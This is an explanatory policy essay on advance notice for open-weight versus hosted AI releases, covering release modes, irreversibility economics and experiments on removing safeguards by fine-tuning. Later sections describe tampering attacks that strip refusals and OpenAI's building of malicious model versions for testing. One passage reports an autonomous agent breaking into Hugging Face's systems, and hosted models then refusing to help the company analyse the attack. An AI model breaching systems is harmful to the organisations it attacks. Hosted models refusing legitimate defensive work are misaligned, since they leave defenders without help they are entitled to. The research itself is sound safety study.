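# Why advance notice matters more for open-weight AI releases than for API deployments

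## Hosted access, published weights and advance notice

In AI policy, advance notice means telling a government about a new AI model before releasing it. A common argument is that notice matters most for models the public can download, because the company can't restrict or withdraw them after release as it could with a model kept on its own servers. A government that first hears of a downloadable model on release day has therefore missed its chance to influence what happens next.

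Open-weight models are no longer far behind the best closed ones. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, estimated that they trailed by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

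A language model calculates its output from an input, such as a question, using learned numbers called weights. Training on many examples sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. Anyone who has the weights has the finished product of the training and doesn't need the data or computing power that went into it.

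An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The label "open source" usually overstates what has been released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. This takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. A user can fine-tune a model to handle a language the developer neglected, or to remove its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself. Others, such as filters that check requests and replies, run separately from the model on the host's machines, and a person running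 a downloaded copy can leave them off.

Weights are useless without hardware to run them, and the main constraint is memory. Each weight takes one byte at 8-bit precision and two bytes at 16-bit. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so the weights alone take up 405 GB or 810 GB. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running it at 8-bit precision required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000, and that running it at 16-bit cost about $300,000. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, the figure was $256,000. Servers and electricity cost extra. Few private individuals will spend that much, though renting the same machines from a cloud provider is often easier.

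Users can also shrink the model, though this lowers its quality somewhat. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has about 744 billion weights according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. At one byte each, they take up 744 GB, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 GB as the minimum, which is only enough for a heavily compressed copy. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can reduce the size even further. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer.

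### What a developer can do after launch

A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests and receive replies. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can update safety filters, cut off users, monitor use or shut the system down (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Published weights run on other people's machines, so each of these powers disappears or weakens.

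| Aim | Host of a hosted model | Developer after publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Switches it off for everyone | Removes its own download page and asks other sites to do the same; existing copies go on working |
| Limit it to some users | Checks identities, blocks accounts, caps use | Sets conditions in a licence and pursues the breaches it hears of |
| Change safeguards or repair a fault | Changes the model or its filters for all users at once | Issues a new version, which users may ignore |
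| Watch for misuse | Monitors requests and replies | Searches public sites for altered copies and relies on reports from others |
| Trace an incident | Keeps logs that tie requests to accounts | Looks for a watermark or fingerprint in the copy, which a determined user can remove |

Withdrawal here means ending or limiting access to a model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which later reached more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way.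 Hosts can also take a whole model out of service, as in the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The weaker powers in the right-hand column still have some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face creates a real barrier for casual users, though motivated ones can look for copies saved or posted elsewhere. Some developers make removal harder from the start. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users that no single party can shut down. But NTIA noted that people tend to run large or popular models in commercial data centres, so a model's size and use affect how far takedown requests can reach.

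Licences restrain only users who care about complying with them. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence terms explicitly prohibited. Cloud companies with customers and lawyers are more likely to comply, and Z.ai wrote the GLM-5.3 licence with such companies in mind. According to IlSoftware.it, the licence requires certain firms that sell access to hosted models, and whose revenue exceeds a threshold, to undergo a security review by Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute suggested in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that a developer who withdraws a harmful model should replace it with a safer one, so that the old one falls out of use sooner.

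Hosting doesn't give complete control either. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a hosted model's safeguards, and thieves can steal the keys that identify paying customers. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and customers have used this service to override the model's safeguards. But a host that notices any of this can act on it, and the change applies to every user.

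### Release modes in between

A model's release mode is the way it reaches its users. The two familiar modes are hosted access and free download, but a developer can also combine them or choose something in between, such as gated access, where only vetted researchers may download the weights. Gated access limits who has the weights only as long as every recipient keeps them private.

Staged release widens access in steps. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, proposed one such sequence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. A small group gets hosted access first, then the general public gets monitored access, and finally the weights may be published. The company places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API use and publication. Customers train the model on their own data, which lets them do more harm than they could with prompts alone, but the weights stay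 on the provider's servers and the provider can still revoke access. Each step, including publication, is supposed to depend on what the previous one revealed about the model and on whether defenders are ready.

Z.ai followed a sequence of this kind with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it presented the model but held back the weights because, KIberblick reports, the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, one of its tests of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous version. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include Z.ai staff, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, broader access and an API came next, and publication waited for the safety evaluations. Z.ai released the weights on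 28 August. Two weeks is short by the standard that NTIA quoted in 2024, when it noted that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years".

Staging appears to have been rare before that. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged deployment in the technical reports of 16 prominent open-weight model families, ten of them among the most downloaded of 2025. Their review also covers split deployment, in which some of a model's layers run on the user's device while the developer keeps the rest on a server. Attackers can already reconstruct the hidden part of small models, and how the difficulty grows with model size is poorly understood. Developers can also encrypt the weights so that they work only with the developer's help, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than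 Llama 3.1 405B has.

In every version of staged release, the developer can go back a step until it publishes the weights. It can publish a hosted model's weights at any later date, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

### Being told, having access, reviewing, approving

People use the word "notice" for at least four arrangements, and a government can do very different things under each.

In the simplest arrangement, which is advance notice in the strict sense, the developer tells the government that a model is coming and perhaps adds the date, the release mode and its own test results. Officials can then ask for a delay or for conditions, but if the developer refuses, they have only the powers, if any, that other laws give them. They can also warn the agencies that protect hospitals or power grids, but they may have little to tell them, since a release date does not reveal which weaknesses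 the model can find.

Access means that government testers can use the model themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. It has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time it signed the latest of these agreements. The companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards.

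The access testers need depends on how the model will be released. Testers with an API account can see how a model behaves with its host's protections in place, which is roughly what the public will get if the model stays hosted. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers need to know what a skilled outsider could get the model to do by altering it. Tse and colleagues therefore call for audits with full access to the weights, in which auditors try to remove the safeguards and elicit dangerous abilities. They warn that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case. The UK AI Security Institute named full-access audits and training data filtering as the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

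A review period gives a government access to a model for a fixed time before release so that it may examine the model. The examiners will usually want to know the marginal risk, which is the risk the release would add to that from models and tools people already have. They can use their findings to ask for specific changes, and the developer can fix a fault before anyone outside has a copy. The British government states in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies decide how to deploy them.

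A review period can also give defenders time to prepare. Thinking Machines compares early access for defenders to the computer security practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately, so it can release a fix before the flaw becomes public. This only works if the government shares what it learns with defenders or lets them use the model themselves.

Under an approval rule, a developer may not release a model until the government agrees, and the government can attach conditions to its agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering such "pre-clearance" of new models in May 2026. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed in June, does not require approval. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers may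 voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days, and the order states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

A rule can combine these arrangements. A developer may have to tell the government about a model but be allowed to release it the next morning. It may also hand over the model for testing without having to wait for the results. A statute that provides for "notice" could therefore give officials anything from a simple notification to the power to block a release.

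### Three claims in one

The argument that advance notice matters more for open-weight models combines three claims, and a reader can accept the first without the others.

1. Published weights cannot be recalled. This concerns copies: once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a government can get all the copies back or stop them from working.

2. Notice is therefore worth more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. This is a comparison. The value of notice is the difference between what a government can achieve if it hears of a model beforehand and what it can achieve if it hears on release day. The claim is that this difference is larger when the developer publishes the weights. It is compatible with notice being useful for hosted models too.

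3. Notice is the only leverage a government has over open-weight models. This rules out every other means of influence, before release or after it. Tse and colleagues see one in the platforms that distribute models and the firms that deploy them, which they call the main remaining levers once weights are public. If those levers work even moderately well, the third claim is false and the second may still be true.

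## The argument from irreversibility and where it can fail

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes this point while also setting out the benefits people claim for open models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes it too.

To argue that advance notice is worth more for open weights, one must explain why it is better to learn of a fault before release than afterwards. Economists worked out an explanation in the 1970s while thinking about forests and roads.

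### Why it can pay to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) described what economists now call the irreversibility effect. Henry's example was a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. A government that fells the trees can't put them back if it later learns that people valued them more than the road, but if it waits, it can still build. A decision-maker who ignores the fact that they may learn more will therefore make permanent choices too readily.

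Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the reasoning with a model of two periods. Applied to an AI release, with invented numbers, it runs as follows. Publishing a model's weights now brings a benefit of 1 in the first period. In the second period there is a 70% chance that the release goes well and brings 6 more, and a 30% chance that it goes badly and costs 10. The developer has three possible outcomes to compare:

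- If it publishes now, it can expect 1 + (0.7 × 6) − (0.3 × 10) = 2.2.
- If it waits but learns nothing in the meantime, it can expect 1.2, because it has given up the first period's benefit.
- If it waits and learns how the release would turn out, it publishes only in the good case and can expect 0.7 × 6 = 4.2.

The information is worth 3, the difference between 4.2 and 1.2. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value", which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

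A company hosting a model with the same odds can launch now, collect the 1, and switch the model off if the news is bad. That gives 5.2, more than it would get by waiting. The host can act on what it learns after launch, whereas a developer who publishes weights can only use what it learned beforehand. This is the main theoretical reason to think notice is worth more for open weights, although the example assumes that the host acts before any harm occurs.

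Irreversibility doesn't rule out publishing. If the first period's benefit were 4 instead of 1, publishing now would give 5.2 and waiting only 4.2. Fisher and Hanemann point out that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

Later economists argued over whether the effect still holds when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many hectares to clear. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, concluded that it holds widely, with few true exceptions. The dispute matters little here, since a developer either publishes a set of weights or doesn't.

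The value of advance notice depends on how long the harm from a release lasts, which can be much shorter than the life of the weight files. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, because an effect may fade by itself or people may manage to undo it. Copies of weights can last indefinitely, but Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected the impact of any one model's weights to shrink as developers released more capable ones.

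### What a delay can teach

The argument for waiting also depends on waiting to produce information. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that researchers can gather without starting a project from information that comes only from starting it. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether a field holds oil. When people can learn only by acting, the case for some early action is stronger.

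Testers can measure whether an unreleased AI model finds software flaws, but how criminals would combine it with other tools may become clear only once they have it. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) found that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn about harms from real-world use, and that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) found that adoption should be gradual, but in its economic model society learns about the risks as time passes.

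This is an argument for staged release, in which the developer tests the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments for a similar reason, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. But hosted use is an imperfect guide to what people will do with weights they can alter.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The regulator may know less than the firm, and the firm may care less about harm to others. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is a ceiling on scale that the regulator sets based on the evidence so far, leaving the firm free to choose below it. The model fits published weights better than hosted access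 because every expansion in it is permanent.

### When any one developer can publish

The irreversibility effect concerns a single decision-maker. When several developers hold similar models, another problem arises, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose every developer wants what is best for society and publishes if it judges that the benefits exceed the harms. Only one needs to publish, so the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

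In the model, no party is reckless or selfish, and each party's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose that publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then wrongly decides to publish about 16% of the time. With N developers, the chance that at least one wrongly decides to publish is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten.

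Özcan and colleagues describe how one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, also affects hosted launches, but Bostrom and colleagues note that it is milder when somebody can undo the mistake. Some harm may still occur before anyone notices.

These percentages depend on the developers making independent errors. Developers who rely on the same public tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, a release would be no more likely with four developers than with one. Companies also have motives other than the common good. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that publishing weights can win users and undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Hosting brings in subscription revenue, so a company may also restrict a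 model more than society would want.

Notice helps with one remedy that Bostrom and colleagues discuss, pooling what the parties know. A government that hears from four developers might learn that three of them decided to hold back a similar model. Someone still needs the authority to decide for the whole group, and notice alone doesn't give a government that authority. Even if a government has it, the problem remains between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it.

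Vetoes create the opposite problem. If any one of four agencies could block a beneficial release with a true value of +1, the same arithmetic implies that at least one would wrongly block it about half the time.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to avoid acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to argue against their paper.

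### A worked example

Neither theory gives the size of the difference between release modes. An illustrative calculation can show which quantities it depends on. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault its developer has missed, such as a dangerous ability or a safeguard that fails. Let d be the chance that a review before release finds the fault and somebody acts on it. Let h be the harm the fault causes per month and D the number of months the harm lasts. The expected harm that notice avoids is then:

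p × d × h × D

Suppose that p is 0.05, d is 0.5 and h is 1. If a host would withdraw the faulty model after 1.5 months, notice avoids 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.0375 months of harm. If the developer publishes the weights and they stay harmful for 12 months, notice avoids 0.30 months of harm, which is eight times as much.

Since p, d and h are the same in both cases, the factor of eight comes entirely from how long the harm lasts (12 divided by 1.5). In practice, differences in h would probably widen the gap, because a host can filter requests and block users before it withdraws a model.

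| Change to the example | Hosted | Open weights | Is notice worth more for open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0375 | 0.30 | Yes, eight times as much |
| A comparable model appears anyway after 4 months | 0.0375 | 0.10 | Yes, 2.7 times as much |
| All the harm comes in the first six weeks | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | No, the same |
| The government cannot or will not act, and nobody else does | 0 | 0 | No, it is worth nothing in either mode |
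| Reviewers catch half as many faults in weights that others can modify | 0.0375 | 0.15 | Yes, four times as much |

The claim that nobody can recall published weights holds in every row, since none of the changes affects the copies. No row supports the claim that notice is the only leverage, because the formula measures what notice achieves and leaves out other ways to reduce the harm. If cloud companies refused to run a faulty model, and this cut its harmful life from 12 months to 9, notice would avoid 0.225 instead of 0.30. The refusal would be a second form of leverage, and it would work even if the government had no advance notice.

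### Comparable models and early harm

If a comparable model appears after four months, the harm from then on would happen even without the first model. Notice about the first model can't prevent that later harm, so D falls to 4. This is the reasoning behind marginal risk, which had become the agreed way to judge the risks of openness by 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Four months is also the low end of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. At the high end, seven months, notice would avoid 0.175. If a comparable model appeared within six weeks, notice would avoid the same amount for both release modes. If one were already available to everyone, notice would avoid nothing for either.

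This calculation treats releases one at a time. If the second developer also has to notify a government, reviewers may catch the same fault in its model, in which case the first model's harm counts for longer than four months. If the second developer works in a country without such a rule, the lower figure probably still applies.

A comparable model also doesn't reach everyone at once. Commey's analysis separates well-equipped attackers, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release, from defenders spread across many organisations. With his illustrative inputs, attackers without access to a restricted model take a little over a year on average to get an adequate substitute, and defenders take about 17 months. On the same inputs, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one after a year, so withholding the model would at that point hold back a larger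 share of defenders than of attackers.

Casual attackers, by contrast, have few ways to get a substitute, so public release gives them nearly the full increase in capability. In the worked example, if half of the harm came from people who would have a substitute after four months and half from people who would go without one for the full year, the average D would be 8 and notice would avoid 0.20. A single figure for the gap between open and closed models can't reflect this difference between attackers, because it measures when models appear and gives little information about who can use them.

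The argument is also weaker when harm comes early. A model that finds flaws in widely used software might do most of its damage in the first weeks, when attackers can use the flaws before companies fix them. Withdrawing a hosted model after six weeks would then be too late, so being able to withdraw it is no advantage. Advance notice still has some value in such cases, but no more for open weights than for hosted models.

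Harm can also start late. Withers notes that new techniques and tools may reveal dangerous abilities after release. Published copies with such an ability could keep causing harm long after a host would have withdrawn the model, which raises D for open weights. But reviewers are also less likely to find the ability before release, which lowers d.

### A power to act, and the will to use it

The chance d depends on both finding a fault and acting on it. A value of 0.5 could mean that reviewers find five faults in eight and that somebody acts on four in five of those. If officials acted on only one in five, notice would avoid 0.075 for open weights and about 0.009 for hosted models. The ratio would still be eight, but both benefits would be small. If nobody acted, both would be zero and notice would provide no leverage.

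The willingness or power to act may also depend on how a model is released. A government might be able to stop a domestic company's hosted launch but have no authority over a foreign developer that publishes weights. If d stayed at 0.5 for hosted models and fell below 0.0625 for open weights, notice would be worth more for hosted models, even though only their hosts can withdraw them.

Officials may also lose the will to follow through. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for a policy that a regulator would still want to carry out at every later stage, whatever the firm has done by then. In their model, the adjustable ceiling is the only such policy that also keeps the best worst-case result. A government that promises a strict review but expects to give way once a popular model is ready has a low d, however strong its legal powers.

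Giving defenders a head start requires no power over the developer. Commey calculates the chance that a defender with early access puts protections in place before either the public release or an attacker's acquisition of a substitute:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protections in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain substitutes, and τ is the length of the early-access period in years. With Commey's illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a year of early access gives a 70% chance of success. Thirty days gives about 18%, and two weeks about 9%. If defenders are slow and attackers fast, with μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a year gives only 11%, and no amount of extra time raises that figure noticeably.

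No one has measured these rates, so a government can't use the percentages to choose the length of a notice period. They do show that a few weeks' notice helps only defenders who can act within weeks. A hospital that needs months to test and install a software update gains little from hearing about a model 30 days before its release.

### Faults that appear after modification

The table assumes that d halves for open weights because reviewers have to allow for what outsiders might do to the weights. Notice is still worth four times as much for open weights as for a hosted model. The advantage disappears only if reviewers catch an eighth as many faults as they would in a hosted model.

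The margin is smaller when two weaknesses occur together. If the detection rate d is 0.25 and a comparable model appears after four months, notice avoids 0.05 for open weights and 0.0375 for hosted models. If d were slightly lower, below about 0.19, notice would avoid more for hosted models than for open weights.

But modification can also raise p, because a copy without its safeguards may have serious faults that the original model didn't. If p doubled while d halved, notice would be worth as much as in the original example. So although open weights can be harder to review, a successful review can also prevent more harm.

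### The cost of delay

So far the example includes only the harm avoided. A review that delays a release also delays its benefits, and it does so for every model, including the great majority that have no serious fault.

If 100 releases are each delayed by one month, with p at 0.05 and d at 0.5, the reviews stop 2.5 faults on average. For open weights, this prevents 30 months of harm but loses 100 months of benefits. The delay is worthwhile if a month of harm from a faulty model is more than 3.3 times as large as a month of benefits from an ordinary one. For hosted models, the reviews prevent only 3.75 months of harm, so a month of harm would have to be almost 27 times as large as a month of benefits.

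On these numbers, a delay is much easier to justify for open weights than for hosted access. But the two delays would be equally hard to justify if a month of access to published weights brought eight times the benefit of a month of hosted access. Delaying open weights would also be harder to justify if a comparable model came out after four months, because the harm would then have to be ten times as large as the benefits of open release.

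Withers lists several of those benefits: researchers can study how a model works, developers can adapt it, and customers can run it on their own machines without depending on a provider. Running a model locally can matter for security, as a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face shows. After an autonomous agent broke into its systems, the company tried to use commercial hosted models to help analyse the attack. According to Commey, they refused because the material contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own servers, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers. Commey cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the case can't show how often hosted models hinder defenders.

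Such losses may be permanent too. An organisation attacked while it waits for a defensive tool can't get its stolen data back when the tool arrives. The irreversibility effect therefore doesn't always favour waiting, since both publishing and delaying can have irreversible consequences.

Commey's wider comparison shows how much depends on these benefits. He compares keeping a model under controlled access, giving selected defenders early access before publication, publishing at once with safeguards, and publishing at once with few restrictions. With his main set of inputs, early access for defenders scores −1.067 on his welfare scale, slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores lower, at −1.459, even though the inputs already include a penalty for open release because nobody can recall the weights.

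Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing at once with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations. Changes in the assumed benefits of release affect the ranking at least as much as changes in how fast attackers find substitutes.

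Giving notice without a waiting period does not delay the release, but d then depends on how much testers can find, and how much the developer is willing to fix, before the planned release date.

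## Experiments on whether safeguards hold once weights are public

The worked example assumed that a faulty open-weight model stays harmful for a year. That would be too pessimistic if the model's built-in safeguards survived modification. A dangerous ability that nobody could unlock would do little harm, so recalling the copies and giving advance notice would both matter less. Researchers have tested whether safeguards survive by modifying models and measuring what the altered copies do.

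Trained-in safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the effort depends on the safeguard. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. The developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

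### Training a model to refuse

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusals in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that other researchers had already hardened against tampering. The team attacked each model in nine ways, ran 40 trials per attack with different settings, and kept the most harmful result. A result counted only if the altered model retained at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason is of little use to an attacker.

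The team rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One hardening method, TAR, lowered this score by 0.12. But the hardened model scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

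Two of the nine methods used only harmless training data, and they also raised the scores. A company that adapts a model to its own business can therefore weaken the safeguards by accident.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Against a deliberately weak attack, one carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-weight model from 0.56 to 0.07. The team also tried different settings for two defences against a full-strength attack, and the score never fell below 0.82. A defence can therefore seem very effective if its developers choose a weak attack to test it.

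Casper and colleagues found that inventors of defences across the field often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. They also found that when other researchers test these defences, the best ones last for several hundred steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

Larger models don't appear to do better. In preliminary tests with fewer attacks, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93. For now, a government should assume that some users of a published model will have a copy that refuses nothing.

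### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering the training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

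The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with questions on harmless biology that overlaps with dangerous biology. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the defence used for comparison, but the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge after the same training.

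However, the filtered models still answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and a search tool could supply such an abstract. A second defence prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with supplied text defeated the safeguards on every model the researchers tested. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help.

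It is debatable how much protection 10,000 steps gives. The full attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the real obstacle to be a shortage of good training material, because even the harmless dataset and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, are less sure. They point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether the need for data would stop a determined attacker.

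Whether filtering training data works also seems to depend on the subject. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. That overlap limits how much filtering can help with the cyber abilities that led Z.ai to hold back GLM-5.3.

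### Suppressing knowledge during training

Defences added after training had failed so often that Casper and colleagues suggested applying them during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

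The measure of resistance was the amount of medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune the model until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
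| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The growing advantage is encouraging, but the largest model used a gentler setting than the others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. At the largest size, a method meant to erase the knowledge after training needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as filtering alone. Suppression somewhat damaged the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but much less than it damaged their medical knowledge.

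The protection is still weak in absolute terms. The largest model learned from roughly 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo the suppression with about 0.01% of that amount. The figures also can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested answers to questions on a narrower subject, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text in general.

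Nobody knows whether these gains continue in models of the size companies now publish. GLM-5.3, for example, has more than 100 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which describes a method that removes individual words instead of whole documents, reports that filtering works better as models grow. But its experiments stop at about 7 billion weights, and it raises the possibility that the trend reverses, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt.

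A discouraging result comes from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI filtered its training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved its use of several biological datasets. With refusals removed from both models, it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose training data had not gone through the same reduction. This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is a much milder step than removing a subject. But it shows that reviewers can learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered the data without details of what it removed.

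### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the potential for misuse by checking how often the model refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI went further before publishing gpt-oss-120b, by building malicious versions of the model and measuring what they could do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

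OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, it used its own best training methods. The first version it trained complied with nearly every unsafe request and kept its general abilities. OpenAI trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

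The release version scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The version trained for biology scored higher than the 20% estimated for human experts. A reviewer who tested only the release version would have seen only the score of zero.

The maliciously altered version of gpt-oss still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI also compared it with o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below "High", its threshold for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

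Further training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused any of these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Developers have worked hard on those weaknesses since, so the result is a poor guide to the cyber risk of models published in 2026.

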